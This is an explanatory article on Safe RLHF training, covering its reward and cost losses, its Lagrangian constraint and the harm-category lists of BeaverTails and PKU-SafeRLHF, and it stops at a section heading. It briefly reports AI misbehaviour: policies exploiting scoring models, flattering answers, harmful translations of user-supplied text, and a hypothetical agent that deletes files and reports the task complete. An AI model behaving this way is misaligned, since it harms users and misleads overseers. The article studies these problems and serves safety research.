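# Fixed Lists of Harm Categories in Safety-Constrained Language Model Training

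## How Safe RLHF trains a language model under a safety constraint

Safe reinforcement learning from human feedback (Safe RLHF) trains a language model to be as helpful as possible while keeping a separate, learned measure of harm below a limit. Dai, Pan and colleagues at Peking University introduced the method in *Safe RLHF* (2023), applied it to a model with seven billion parameters, and released their data and code.

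In Safe RLHF, human annotators check a model's answers against a fixed list of 14 kinds of harm and mark an answer safe only if it poses none of those risks. A neural network then learns to predict their judgements, and training keeps the predicted harm low. No finite list covers every harm, so it remains an open question how this training affects harms that are not on the list. The model might learn to avoid them too, or the pressure against the listed harms might shift its answers toward them. Which is more plausible depends a good deal on how the annotators' marks are turned into a score and how that score affects the model.

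### Training from human feedback

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and so to every complete response. In reinforcement learning, the model is called a *policy*, written π. Given a prompt x, it defines a probability distribution π(y|x) over responses y. Training adjusts the policy's parameters so that good responses become more probable. Nobody can write down a formula for a helpful answer, but people can usually tell which of two answers they prefer, so reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses these preferences to measure how good a response is.

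Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, set out the usual sequence. Developers first fine-tune a model on example prompts with good responses. They then sample pairs of responses from it, ask people to pick the better one in each pair, and fit a *reward model*, a network that gives any response a single number. To get from choices to numbers they rely on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It supposes that each response has a hidden score R, and that the probability of a person preferring response y₁ to response y₂ is

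P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ( R(x, y₁) − R(x, y₂) ), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ turns any number into a probability. Here that number is the difference between two scores, so equal scores give 50% and a lead of 2 points gives 88%. Adding ten to every score leaves the predictions unchanged, which is harmless for ranking answers but becomes a problem when someone wants to set a limit.

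In the reinforcement learning stage the policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm, usually proximal policy optimization (PPO), makes the high-scoring ones more probable. Maximizing the score alone tends to degrade the text, because a learned score is only an approximation and hard optimization finds its errors. Developers therefore keep a frozen copy of the starting model, the *reference model* π₀, and charge the policy for drifting away from it:

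maximize E( R(x, y) ) − β · KL( π ‖ π₀ ).

Here E is the average over prompts and the policy's own responses. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ), and multiplying it by β gives the *KL penalty*. A response that is ten times as probable under the policy as under the reference model is penalized by β times the natural logarithm of ten, or about 2.3β.

### Why two scores instead of one

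In ordinary RLHF, annotators judge which response is better overall, so they have to weigh helpfulness against harm in a single choice. Dai and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for help in becoming a serial killer. One response refuses, while the other begins to lay out a plan and so follows the instruction more fully. Different annotators will weigh helpfulness and harm differently, and the reward model is then trained on their mixed judgments.

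In Safe RLHF, annotators label each response to a prompt as safe or unsafe, then rank the responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. Two responses being compared may both be safe or both unsafe. The 2024 conference version of *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues) reports that annotators agreed with one another 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety, a modest improvement over the 61.65% agreement when they gave one overall preference. Training on the overall preferences also made the model more helpful, but it reduced harm far less than Safe RLHF did.

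Separating helpfulness from harmlessness also lets Safe RLHF treat harmlessness as a limit to meet instead of another quantity to maximize. If training maximized harmlessness, a model could always score higher by refusing more, up to refusing everything, which is safe but useless. With a limit, extra caution doesn't improve the model's score once it has met the limit, so training can focus on helpfulness.

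### The reward loss and the cost loss

The reward model in Safe RLHF is the standard one. It begins as a copy of LLaMA-7B, an open model from Meta, with a new final layer that outputs one number. Writing y₁ for the more helpful response of a pair and y₂ for the other, its training minimizes

L(R) = −E( log σ( R(x, y₁) − R(x, y₂) ) ).

The expression inside the logarithm is the probability the reward model gives to the choice the annotator made. The loss is close to zero when that probability is close to one, and grows quickly when the model ranks the pair in the wrong order.

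A second network of the same size, the *cost model* C, learns harm. Its data contain the harmlessness rankings and, for each response, a sign s taken from the safety label: s = +1 if the response is harmful and s = −1 if it is harmless. Its loss is

L(C) = −E( log σ( C(x, y₁) − C(x, y₂) ) ) − E( log σ( s₁ · C(x, y₁) ) + log σ( s₂ · C(x, y₂) ) ).

In the cost data, the "winner" y₁ is the *more harmful* response, because a higher cost means more harm. In the serial killer example, the plan is the winner in both the helpfulness comparison and the harm comparison.

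The comparison term, which contains C(x, y₁) − C(x, y₂), trains the cost model to rank responses. Bradley-Terry scores have no fixed zero, so this term cannot set the boundary between safe and unsafe responses. The sign terms put that boundary at zero. For a harmful response, the loss contains log σ(C), which training can bring near zero only by making C clearly positive. For a harmless response, it contains log σ(−C), which pushes C below zero.

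Dai and colleagues show that these terms are themselves Bradley-Terry comparisons with an imaginary response y₀, which lies exactly on the border between safe and unsafe and has cost zero. A harmful response should rank as more harmful than y₀ with probability σ(C(x, y) − 0), and a harmless response should rank as less harmful with probability σ(0 − C(x, y)). Both expressions equal σ(s · C(x, y)), where s is +1 for a harmful response and −1 for a harmless one, so nobody has to write y₀.

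In a hypothetical example, the cost model gives the plan a cost of +2 and the refusal a cost of −2. The comparison term contributes 0.02 to the loss and the two sign terms contribute 0.13 each, for a total loss of about 0.27. If both costs rise by four, to +6 and +2, the comparison term stays the same because the gap between them is unchanged. But the refusal's cost is now positive, which classifies it as unsafe, so its sign term rises from 0.13 to 2.13.

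Without the sign terms, an ordinary preference model ranked pairs by harm with 69.5% accuracy on first-round data, but it matched the safety labels only 55.4% of the time, when about half of the responses were safe. Adding the sign terms raised these accuracies to 74.47% and 95.62%. The comparison term also mattered, since harmlessness improved much less when the researchers used a plain safety classifier's output as the cost.

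The harm list affects this loss through s. A response that falls under none of the 14 categories gets s = −1 whatever else it contains, and training then pushes its cost below zero. The comparison term depends instead on which response the annotators ranked as more harmful.

### From every response to the average

What the researchers wanted was a guarantee for each answer. In their first statement of the problem, the policy maximizes E( R(x, y) ) subject to

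C(x, y) ≤ 0 for every prompt x and every response y that the policy produces.

They did not train on this condition. Du, Kong and Srikant (2025), in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, give the reason: it requires the cost of every possible response to stay below zero, which is very hard to secure with a neural network. Dai and colleagues put an average in its place:

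maximize J(R) = E( R(x, y) ) subject to J(C) = E( C(x, y) ) + d ≤ 0.

The researchers choose the number d. The constraint is met when the average cost is at most the threshold, −d. Their conference slides, *Safe RLHF* (2024), describe d as a setting "to overshoot the constraint", meaning to aim for more safety than the minimum required. A model can meet the constraint on average and still give a few very bad answers. *Beyond Average Safety* (Entesari and Fazlyab, 2026) proves this weakness for a related kind of fine-tuning.

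The threshold was 0 in the first training round and −3 in the second and third. At 0, a policy may produce one response with cost +4 for every response with cost −4. A threshold of −3 requires the average cost to be −3 or lower. Under the function σ, a cost of 0 corresponds to a 50% chance of an unsafe label and a cost of −3 to a chance of about 5%, so most responses must score as clearly safe, not just marginally safe. Some unsafe responses can still occur, since nine responses at −4 and one at +6 also average −3. Costs are also not exactly comparable between rounds, because the researchers fitted a new cost model in each one.

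### The multiplier and one training step

To handle the limit, Dai and colleagues use a Lagrangian, a standard device that turns a constraint into a price. With θ for the policy's parameters, the problem becomes

min over θ, max over λ ≥ 0, of −J(R) + λ · J(C).

The Lagrange multiplier λ is the weight on cost. If the average cost exceeds the threshold, J(C) is positive and a larger λ makes the whole expression larger, so the maximization raises λ until the policy's average cost comes down to the threshold. If the average cost is below the threshold, λ falls. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, call λ a "shadow price for harmfulness".

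In practice training alternates between small changes to θ and small changes to λ. The rule for λ is

ln λ(new) = ln λ(old) + α · λ(old) · J(C),

where α is a step size. Working with the logarithm keeps λ above zero.

In the second round, λ starts at 0.5, α is 0.04 and the threshold is −3. At each step, the policy receives a batch of prompts and generates two responses to each. The reward model and the cost model each give a finished response a single score, while the KL penalty, with β = 0.1, applies at every token. PPO then shifts the parameters toward responses with a high value of (R − λC)/(1 + λ). At λ = 0.5, helpfulness has two thirds of the weight and cost has one third.

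The next step updates the multiplier, λ. The researchers estimate the average cost with a moving average over recent responses. Suppose this average is −1. The cost model already rates the typical answer as safe, but the limit is −3, so J(C) = −1 + 3 = 2 and the constraint is still violated. The logarithm of λ rises by 0.04 × 0.5 × 2 = 0.04, which raises λ from 0.50 to 0.52 and gives harm slightly more weight in the next batch. If the moving average later reaches −4, J(C) becomes negative and λ starts to fall.

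Dividing by 1 + λ also keeps the KL penalty at a fixed strength, which is β in the published version and half of β in the preprint. Dai and colleagues subtract the penalty from the reward and add it to the cost, so the combined signal contains it 1 + λ times before the division. A rising λ therefore shifts weight from helpfulness to avoiding harm without increasing the penalty for moving away from the reference model. A further loss term keeps the policy close to a set of ordinary instruction-following examples.

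For a fixed λ one can write down where such training is heading. Liu, Zheng and Sun (2024), in *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization*, show that without the division the best possible policy is

π(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · exp( ( R(x, y) − λ · C(x, y) ) / β ).

Each response starts with its probability under the reference model, then gains or loses probability according to its net score. Two responses with the same reward and the same cost keep their original relative odds. For this undivided form, Chittepu and colleagues (2026) also prove that raising λ never raises the average cost.

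Dai and colleagues compared Safe RLHF, which adjusts the weight on cost (λ) during training, with seven fixed weights from 0.01 to 100. Weights of 5 and above, or 0.5 and below, improved either helpfulness or harmlessness at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better but still fell short of Safe RLHF in evaluations by GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI. The adaptive method also needs tuning. *Lagrangian Methods*, part of the documentation for the safe reinforcement learning library OmniSafe, warns that a large starting value or step size for λ can leave the reward low, while small ones risk violating the constraint.

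### Three rounds, from Alpaca-7B to Beaver-v3

The researchers started from Alpaca-7B, a version of LLaMA-7B fine-tuned on 52,000 instruction examples. They chose it partly because it gave both harmful and harmless answers to the same prompt, which made comparisons between answers informative. Three rounds of Safe RLHF produced Beaver-v1, Beaver-v2 and Beaver-v3.

Each round begins with a set of prompts, which in the first round came mainly from public safety datasets. Before each later round, the researchers attacked the latest model themselves (red-teaming) and added the prompts that drew unsafe responses. When asked for the ideal murder weapon, for example, Beaver-v1 declined to answer but then discussed knives and pistols anyway. Beaver-v2 explained the advantages of restricting access to education when asked to.

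The latest model then produced three to six responses to each prompt, and annotators labeled and ranked them. The 70 annotators, selected from about 200 candidates, had each matched the researchers' answers at least 90% of the time in a screening test. The researchers rechecked at least a tenth of every batch. They used the new labels to fit new reward and cost models, then ran the reinforcement learning stage again.

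Each later round uses the previous round's model as its reference model, so the KL penalty limits drift within a round, but nothing directly limits how far Beaver-v3 can drift from Alpaca-7B.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting and reference model | Alpaca-7B | Beaver-v1 | Beaver-v2 |
| Resulting model | Beaver-v1 | Beaver-v2 | Beaver-v3 |
| Threshold on average cost | 0 | −3 | −3 |
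| Starting λ | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Step size α | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Prompts | 5,318 | 4,893 | 5,550 |
| of which from red-teaming | 0 | 464 | 636 |
| Pairs of responses | 31,335 | 30,523 | 33,300 |
| of which both unsafe | 13,687 | 6,339 | 1,973 |

Pairs in which both responses were unsafe fell from 44% of the total to 6%, in line with the fall in harmful answers that human evaluators found in the finished models. This improvement made responses harder for the cost model to classify. Counted pair by pair, about half of the responses were unsafe in the first round, but only about one in nine in the third. Between those rounds, the cost model's accuracy on safety labels dropped from 95.62% to 85.88%. If the third round's test data had the same mix as its pairs, marking every response safe would have been about 89% accurate, which is better than the cost model did.

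A policy trained for too long against the same two models can also learn to exploit their errors. The researchers therefore compared versions saved at different points in a run and picked one that was well trained but not yet over-optimized. They compared them using a small human evaluation and another pair of scoring models fitted on data from all the rounds. A round took about two weeks of annotation, one week of quality control and 10 to 20 hours of computation. Annotation cost about $70,000 in total and equipment about $120,000.

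Later researchers have replaced much of Safe RLHF's training procedure but kept its split between reward and cost. Liu and colleagues keep both learned scores but drop reinforcement learning. The 2025 method of Chittepu and colleagues also keeps both scores, but it omits the sign terms and adds a safety test on held-out data. The 2026 method of Chittepu and colleagues applies R − λC while a frozen model generates text. Du and colleagues keep separate helpfulness and harm comparisons but fit no explicit reward or cost model. They train one language model directly on the helpfulness comparisons, then use it in training a second on the harm comparisons. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) starts from the same problem of maximizing helpfulness within limits on harm.

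## How the harm lists are written and applied, and what they leave out

People decide whether a response counts as harmful in the cost loss by checking it against a list. Dai and colleagues took the list in Safe RLHF from *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023), another Peking University project with many of the same researchers, and modeled their instructions to annotators on its guide. On average, about three people checked each of the 99,734 distinct question-answer pairs in BeaverTails for the list's 14 kinds of harm.

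### The 14 categories of BeaverTails

The table combines the formal definitions with the examples in the annotators' guide.

| Category | What falls under it |
|---|---|
| Hate speech, offensive language | Hostility toward a person or group; vulgar or crude language |
| Discrimination, stereotype, injustice | Unfair treatment of groups; failure to object to a prejudiced question |
| Violence, aiding and abetting, incitement | Physical harm and threats; help with crimes or encouragement of them |
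| Financial crime, property crime, theft | Fraud, bribery, tax evasion, hacking, copyright infringement |
| Privacy violation | Unauthorized use of personal data, stalking |
| Drug abuse, weapons, banned substances | Illegal drugs and firearms, controlled chemicals, ivory |
| Non-violent unethical behavior | Lying, cheating, rumors, bullying, plagiarism |
| Sexually explicit, adult content | Pornography, sexual messages, sexual harassment |
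| Controversial topics, politics | One-sided opinions on divisive questions or public figures |
| Misinformation about ethics, laws and safety | False or misleading statements on these matters |
| Terrorism, organized crime | Terrorist propaganda, human trafficking, organ sales |
| Self-harm | Suicide, self-injury, content that encourages either |
| Animal abuse | Cruelty and neglect, but not pest control |
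| Child abuse | Physical, emotional or sexual abuse, neglect, exploitation |

Some of these categories are narrow and others are very broad. Non-violent unethical behavior is defined as "any behavior that is morally or ethically wrong but does not involve violence". Its examples include lying and cheating, and the guide adds nuisance calls and artificially raised prices. "Controversial topics" is nearly as broad, covering even eating dog meat and remarks about singers. An answer that expresses a strong personal opinion on such a subject counts as unsafe.

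A harm may be on the list even if no category is named for it, because one category, read literally, could cover almost any misconduct. A better test is whether an annotator who followed the definitions and the guide would mark an answer unsafe because of that harm. Some cases remain doubtful under this test, since the guide excuses some things that the definitions, read literally, would cover.

A listed harm can also be scarce in the data. Ji and colleagues identify child abuse and animal abuse as underrepresented, so a cost model has fewer examples of them to learn from.

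### How annotators label and rank answers

In the first stage, an annotator reads a question and its answer together and checks the pair against the 14 harm categories. The pair is safe only if it poses no risk in any of them. A pair can be safe even if the question is dangerous, because a good answer can remove the danger. For example, if a user asks how to steal from a grocery store and the model replies that stealing is illegal and has serious consequences, the pair is safe.

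Training then no longer uses the individual category marks, so the cost loss contains no information about whether an unsafe answer involved drugs or defamation. Ji and colleagues also tried keeping the categories separate, computing the cost from the outputs of 14 classifiers. GPT-4 preferred the resulting model to Alpaca-7B on harmlessness in 64.50% of comparisons when the cost was the highest of the 14 probabilities, and in 59.07% when it was their average. With the usual cost model, the figure was 82.57%. One likely reason is that the number of categories an answer falls under is a poor guide to how harmful it is.

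In the second stage, the annotator receives several answers to one prompt, each with its safety label, and ranks them once for harmlessness and once for helpfulness. In the harmlessness ranking, every unsafe answer must rank below every safe one. Annotators who think a label is wrong can flag the answer and rank it by the label they believe correct, and the researchers then recheck the comparison.

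This rule gives the list a second way to influence the cost model. Suppose a user asks about a hopeless business plan. One answer praises the plan and urges the user to invest their savings, while another explains its flaws but calls it a vulgar name. If the annotator finds no category for the flattery, they label the first answer safe. They label the second unsafe because it contains offensive language. They must then rank the flattering answer as less harmful, whatever they think of the likely consequences.

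Annotators have more freedom when ranking two safe answers. They are to prefer the one with more objective evidence, a more neutral stance, a more balanced view, less legal risk and less ambiguous wording. A flat refusal is safe but ranks below an answer that adds advice, facts, or legal and moral guidance. Annotators are also to favor answers that pose no "additional risks", which could include harms outside the 14 categories. An annotator who thinks of an unlisted harm can therefore rank a safe answer lower because of it, but the guide has no instruction to look for such harms.

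The helpfulness ranking does not account for safety or correctness. According to the guide, law and morality are unimportant here, and "what is important is to get the job done". When two answers are about equally helpful, the one that is more persuasive, specific, credible and influential should rank higher.

Annotators don't rank honesty separately. They consider it only where law, morality or personal safety is involved, and then as part of safety. Confident falsehoods on other subjects therefore don't affect the safety label, and the helpfulness ranking may even reward them for being persuasive. Only the preference for objective evidence among safe answers counts against them.

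### Why the researchers adopted categories

At first, BeaverTails annotators judged whether a pair was safe and ranked the answers in a single pass instead of two stages. They often disagreed with the researchers about what a harmless reply to a harmful question looks like, especially about how far a wrong answer counts as harmful and how an assistant should handle subjects such as gun control and marijuana legalization. In the first two weeks, the researchers rejected every batch that the annotation company had inspected.

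Ji and colleagues then replaced the general question of harm with yes-or-no questions about specific categories. Agreement in their quality checks rose by about 15%. Over two months it rose from 60–70% to 88–92%, and they credit much of this to the new procedure. Some of it probably came from practice and from the many meetings between the two teams during the same period.

Those figures measure how often annotators agreed with the researchers. Annotators agreed with each other 81.68% of the time on the safety label, 62.39% on the helpfulness ranking and 60.91% on the harmlessness ranking. About 55% of the labels were "unsafe", so two people labeling at random in that proportion would agree about 51% of the time. The safety label is thus fairly consistent, while agreement on the harmlessness ranking is not far above the 50% expected from guessing which of two answers is safer.

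An open question such as "is this answer harmful?" can cover any harm, but people answered it too inconsistently for the researchers to use. A fixed list solved this problem. However, high agreement among annotators is only weak evidence that the list covers the relevant harms. For example, if no category includes flattery, 70 well-trained annotators can all agree that a flattering answer is safe.

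### From 14 categories to 19

*PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024) is a larger successor to BeaverTails, with 265,000 question-and-answer pairs and a new list of harm categories. Annotators again mark a pair safe only if it is harmless in every category. The last column of the table shows the closest BeaverTails category for each harm.

| PKU-SafeRLHF category | Definition in brief | Nearest BeaverTails category |
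|---|---|---|
| Endangering national security | Subversion, secession, theft of state secrets | Terrorism, in part |
| Insulting behavior | Insults and defamation | Hate speech |
| Discriminatory behavior | Unfair treatment by race, gender, religion or disability | Discrimination |
| Endangering public health | Acts that may spread disease or affect public health | Misinformation, in part |
| Copyright issues | Unauthorized copying or distribution | Financial crime |
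| Violence | Physical force, intimidation, psychological abuse | Violence |
| Drugs | Illegal production, transport, sale or use | Drug abuse |
| Privacy violation | Misuse of personal information, illegal surveillance | Privacy violation |
| Economic crime | Fraud, tax evasion, money laundering | Financial crime |
| Mental manipulation | Covert, deceptive or exploitative influence that benefits the manipulator | Unethical behavior, in part |
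| Human trafficking | Trade in people for labor or sexual exploitation | Organized crime |
| Physical harm | Bodily injury, intended or not | Violence, self-harm |
| Sexual content | Illegal pornography, acts without consent | Sexually explicit content |
| Cybercrime | Hacking, identity theft, viruses, scams | Financial crime |
| Disrupting public order | Disturbances that obstruct the working of society | Violence, incitement |
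| Environmental damage | Damage to nature and ecosystems | None |
| Psychological harm | Acts that lead to distress or mental health problems | Self-harm, in part |
| White-collar crime | Embezzlement, bribery, insider trading | Financial crime |
| Animal abuse | Cruelty that causes animals pain | Animal abuse |

Much of the list's extra length comes from splitting older categories. Financial and property crime now corresponds to four categories, two of which, economic crime and white-collar crime, still overlap heavily (correlation 0.55). Environmental damage is the clearest addition. Mental manipulation and psychological harm also matter because they describe ways a conversation itself could hurt someone.

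The longer list is narrower in some places. It drops the categories for non-violent unethical behavior, controversial topics and misinformation, as well as the separate categories for self-harm and child abuse. Its definition for drugs no longer includes weapons. Parts of the missing categories survive in the examples, such as suicide under psychological harm and the exploitation of children under sexual content. But a student's request for help with a harmless-looking lie to a parent and a blunt opinion about a politician both had a clear place on the old list and have none on the new one.

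PKU-SafeRLHF also grades unsafe pairs by severity. Minor harm breaks no law, has a small effect and needs only simple personal measures. Moderate harm calls for government or professional intervention and can include a person's death. Severe harm affects whole groups and requires national or international resources. For privacy, the examples are revealing a friend's contact details (minor), disclosing health records (moderate) and a breach that exposes millions of people (severe). Ji, Hong and colleagues (2025) report in *PKU-SafeRLHF*, the conference version of the same work, that 72.5% of the unsafe pairs were moderate, 14% severe and 13.5% minor. These levels are used to train a separate classifier for filtering, but the cost loss gives a harmful response the same sign whether its harm is minor or severe.

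In another change, GPT-4 suggested labels and analyzed each pair, and the human annotators refined their judgments with this output in front of them. Agreement between the various groups of people and GPT-4 ranged from 82.3% to 88.2%. These rates are higher than in BeaverTails, but the judgments weren't fully independent, since the annotators could read GPT-4's analysis first.

Correctness is again part of the helpfulness ranking, where accuracy now has the highest priority. If both answers to a prompt are wrong, annotators discard the pair. Training on this dataset therefore discourages falsehoods through the reward rather than the constraint, even where the safety label permits them.

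The list also influenced which prompts the annotators judged. Language models wrote 77.6% of the prompts, one harm category at a time, using 30 examples per category and instructions to break one of that category's safety guidelines. Harms without a category had no such set of prompts. BeaverTails took its questions from existing collections of attempts to provoke a model, which were less closely tied to its own categories.

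The annotators' instructions are looser than the list. They define "unsafe" as harm to physical, psychological, social, economic, political, emotional "or other aspects", and one worked example assigns the category "negative pessimism", which is not among the 19. Annotators may therefore have marked some unlisted harms as unsafe, although the formal rule counts a pair as safe if it falls into none of the 19 categories. The instructions also limit what counts as unsafe, by warning against "excessive extrapolation" from an answer to its possible consequences.

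*Safe RLHF-V* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses a related list for models that handle images as well as text. The list has 20 categories in nine groups, including one for false information in general and another for deception in personal relationships. The severity guide for images names some different categories, such as misinformation about science and technology. The same falsehood can therefore be a listed harm in one of this research group's datasets but not in another.

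### Omissions by subject

Ji and colleagues acknowledge in *BeaverTails* that a model's answers could do kinds of harm that the 14 categories miss, and they planned to add new categories where necessary. The 2024 successor repeats the warning for its 19 categories, and the 2025 version adds that specialized fields such as law, medicine and finance carry "unique risks not fully captured by the current 19 harm categories". The researchers don't specify in these statements which harms are missing, but comparing possible harms with the written definitions identifies some of them.

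Ordinary falsehoods are the clearest case, because the BeaverTails guide deals with one explicitly. A user asks what happened on January 6, and the model describes a Ukrainian presidential election in 2021 that never took place. The guide marks this answer as safe because the error has nothing to do with safety, law or morality. Telling someone that it is safe to eat 4,000 milligrams of salt is unsafe, because a person could act on it and be harmed. Lying is listed under unethical behavior, and that category could cover a model that helps a user lie, but the January 6 example shows that it does not cover a plain error in the model's own answer.

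PKU-SafeRLHF has no harm category for falsehood itself, so a false statement counts as harmful only if it fits another category. A false claim about vaccines could fall under endangering public health, and deliberate deception for gain could fall under mental manipulation or fraud. The examples of minor manipulation include misleading information that reaches only a few people, so a strict annotator might label more falsehoods as harmful. An innocent mistake about history or geography still fits no category and is penalized only in the helpfulness ranking.

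BeaverTails partly covers flattery of the user's views, which researchers call sycophancy. If a user makes an antisemitic remark and the model answers "I agree!", the pair is unsafe because the answer doesn't rebut the prejudice. Agreement with a user's politics can also be unsafe, as a strong opinion on a controversial topic. Praise for a bad poem or a doomed investment is harder to classify. An annotator might call it dishonest and therefore unethical, but the guide gives no such example. PKU-SafeRLHF covers flattery even less. Its definition of mental manipulation requires the act to be deliberate, covert and for the manipulator's benefit, and it is far from obvious that a language model's flattery meets those conditions. Ji and colleagues list sycophancy among the undesirable behaviors of language models in their review of earlier research, but no category mentions it.

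Neither text list names fostering dependence, in which a user comes to rely on a model for company or for decisions they used to make themselves. The psychological harm category in PKU-SafeRLHF would cover the result if the user suffered distress or mental illness. The closest category in BeaverTails is self-harm, whose definition includes emotional harm that people inflict on themselves. But dependence usually develops over many pleasant and individually harmless exchanges, so an annotator who sees only one question and one answer would have to guess at the pattern.

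The lists cover only some kinds of poor professional advice. In BeaverTails, dangerous medical advice and false statements of the law both fall under the category that includes misinformation about safety. Both text lists treat financial harm mainly as crime, so lawful advice that ruins someone can easily go unflagged. For example, advising someone to put their pension into one volatile stock is not a crime and usually not a false statement.

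### Omissions by form

Other harms concern subjects that are on the lists but take a form that the annotators never had to judge. The definitions may cover these harms, but the data contains no examples of them.

One such form is a harmful result that builds up over many turns. A user might ask about a chemical, then where to buy its ingredients, and later about the right temperature, with no single answer revealing much. BeaverTails lists instructions for an illegal weapon as a harm, so an annotator who saw the whole conversation could mark it unsafe. But although many of the BeaverTails questions came from dialogues, the researchers kept only the first question of each, and the prompts average 13.6 words. Safe RLHF is also limited to single-turn conversations, as Dai and colleagues note. PKU-SafeRLHF has longer prompts, averaging about 28 tokens, but its annotators still judge one prompt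 and one answer at a time.

Actions by agents fit the format even less well. An agent is a model that uses tools to carry out tasks, such as sending email or changing files. Several definitions describe harmful conduct that an agent could commit, such as unauthorized access to data or online fraud, but the annotators judged written answers. If an agent deletes the wrong folder and reports that the task is complete, its text looks harmless. The definitions also barely cover such accidents. Physical harm in PKU-SafeRLHF includes unintended injury, but no category covers the unintended loss of a user's files or money.

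Finally, a user can supply harmful text as part of an innocent task, such as translating a document that explains how to build a bomb. Annotators judge the question and answer together, so they should label this pair unsafe because the translation contains the instructions. But the prompts in both datasets are short, so few could include a document, and most of the questions ask for something harmful outright.

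*Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (Chu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models go along with such requests. The researchers used a model without safety training to write harmful texts on ten subjects, all of them types of harassment, hate, self-harm, sexual content or violence. They kept the 1,357 texts that OpenAI's moderation classifier flagged as harmful. They then asked nine models with ordinary safety training to perform nine everyday tasks on each text, such as translating, summarizing or extending it. The same classifier judged each model's 12,213 responses.

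Models produced harmful responses more often when a task relied more on the supplied text. The average rate was 51.2% for translation, 40.0% for summaries and 31.9% for polishing the text, but only 7.1% for writing new posts on the same topic. Results also varied by model. With Llama 3, an open model from Meta, a given text led to harmful output on an average of 0.18 of the nine tasks. The average was 3.20 for GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025, and 1.91 for the older GPT-4 Turbo.

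Chu and colleagues attribute this to the fact that most safety training teaches models to refuse harmful requests and to withhold their own harmful knowledge, and a translation request triggers neither behavior. Telling the models to check the text for safety first substantially reduced harmful responses, which suggests that they could often recognize harmful material but did not check for it unless told to.

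How much of this is harmful is debatable. Chu and colleagues point out that a translators' code of ethics requires professionals to refuse material that could harm the public. But police and content moderators need faithful translations of extremist writing, and a classifier that judges only the output cannot tell these uses from harmful ones. None of the nine models was trained with Safe RLHF, so their rates can't be applied to the Beaver models. Still, BeaverTails has a category for each broad subject in the experiment, and the nine models had safety training on similar kinds of harm. They failed because of the form of the request, and adding subjects to a list would not by itself fix that.

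## The view that the cost model learns harm in general

The gaps in the list would matter much less if the cost model learned what unsafe answers have in common. On this view, the categories help annotators label answers consistently, and the cost model trained on those labels would give a high cost to harmful answers of any kind, including unlisted kinds. Ji and colleagues lend this some support when they write that the 14 categories "serve to guide the annotators" in choosing the safety label, although they don't claim that the cost model covers unlisted harms.

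### One score for every kind of harm

The cost model in BeaverTails is a language model with a linear final layer. When the network reaches the end of a question and answer, its internal state is a long list of numbers, h, which the final layer turns into one cost:

C(x, y) = w · h(x, y) + b.

Here w contains a learned weight for each number in h, and b is a constant. A drug recipe, a racial slur and a plan for tax fraud must all raise this one sum. The underlying language model has already learned much about wrongdoing from its training text. If some feature of h rises with every kind of harm, putting a large weight on that feature reduces the loss for all 14 categories. The cost model would then also respond to harms outside those categories.

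The loss also puts different harms on a common scale. Annotators rank only responses to the same prompt, so they seldom compare a drug recipe with a slur. But the sign terms compare every harmful response, whatever its category, with the same imaginary borderline response, y₀.

Rankings supply much of the remaining training signal. BeaverTails contains 361,903 harmlessness comparisons and 333,963 safety labels, and the labels are often not enough to determine which answer is less harmful. By the third round of Safe RLHF, when unsafe answers had become rare, at least seven in nine pairs contained two safe answers. Annotators had to rank these pairs on other grounds, which could include a harm that the list omits.

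Such rankings can lead training to discourage an unlisted harm even when the harmful answer is labeled safe, as long as the cost model gives that answer a higher cost than the alternatives. Suppose annotators tend to rank flattery below candor, and the cost model learns to give a flattering answer a cost of −1 and a candid one −4. Both costs are below zero, so the model classes both answers as safe. But training favors responses with a high value of R − λC, so at λ = 0.5 the candid answer gains 1.5 points on the flattering one.

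The strength of this effect depends on how often annotators notice such harms. They often disagreed about harmlessness rankings, so an occasional judgment about flattery would be hard to distinguish from noise.

The single score also doesn't show that the cost model learned a single concept of harm, because the weighted sum could add up 14 separate detectors, much as a total exam mark adds up marks in separate subjects. A cost model with separate detectors could give the same scores on listed harms as one that had learned harm in general, and the two would differ only on harms for which no detector exists.

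### Replacing the score with 14 classifiers

Ji and colleagues also tried using 14 classifiers as the cost, which kept the harm categories separate. In GPT-4's comparisons with Alpaca-7B, the resulting models did worse on both helpfulness and harmlessness than models trained with the cost model.

| Cost used in training | Preferred to Alpaca-7B on harmlessness | Preferred to Alpaca-7B on helpfulness |
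|---|---|---|
| Cost model trained on rankings and labels | 82.57% | 85.57% |
| Highest of 14 probabilities | 64.50% | 74.00% |
| Average of 14 probabilities | 59.07% | 69.43% |

The cost model trained on rankings beat the better of the two alternatives by 18 percentage points on harmlessness and by more than 11 on helpfulness.

Averaging the probabilities across the 14 categories can make a mildly offensive answer count as worse than one that certainly concerns illegal drugs. The drug answer scores 1/14, or about 0.07, if it fits no other category, while a mildly offensive answer with a probability of 0.3 in each of four categories scores about 0.09. Taking the highest probability avoids this problem, but it can give nearly the same score to a clear minor offense and a clear grave one, because a classifier learns whether an answer belongs to a category, not how harmful it is. Rankings contain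 information about the degree of harm, and the experiment suggests that this information helps.

Leaving out the rankings may have mattered more than splitting harm into 14 parts, because the plain safety classifier that Dai and colleagues tried also fell short, and it had no separate categories. The use of probabilities, which are never negative, may also have contributed to the gap. Their average can't fall below a limit of zero, unlike the average of the cost model's scores, so λ would have kept rising throughout training unless the researchers adjusted the limit.

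None of this tests unlisted harms. Both kinds of cost came from answers that annotators had checked against all 14 categories, and Ji and colleagues withheld no category from either. The win rates are also not broken down by kind of harm. A cost model that accurately judged degrees of harm within the 14 categories but recognized no harms outside them could have produced the same results.

### What different harms share inside a language model

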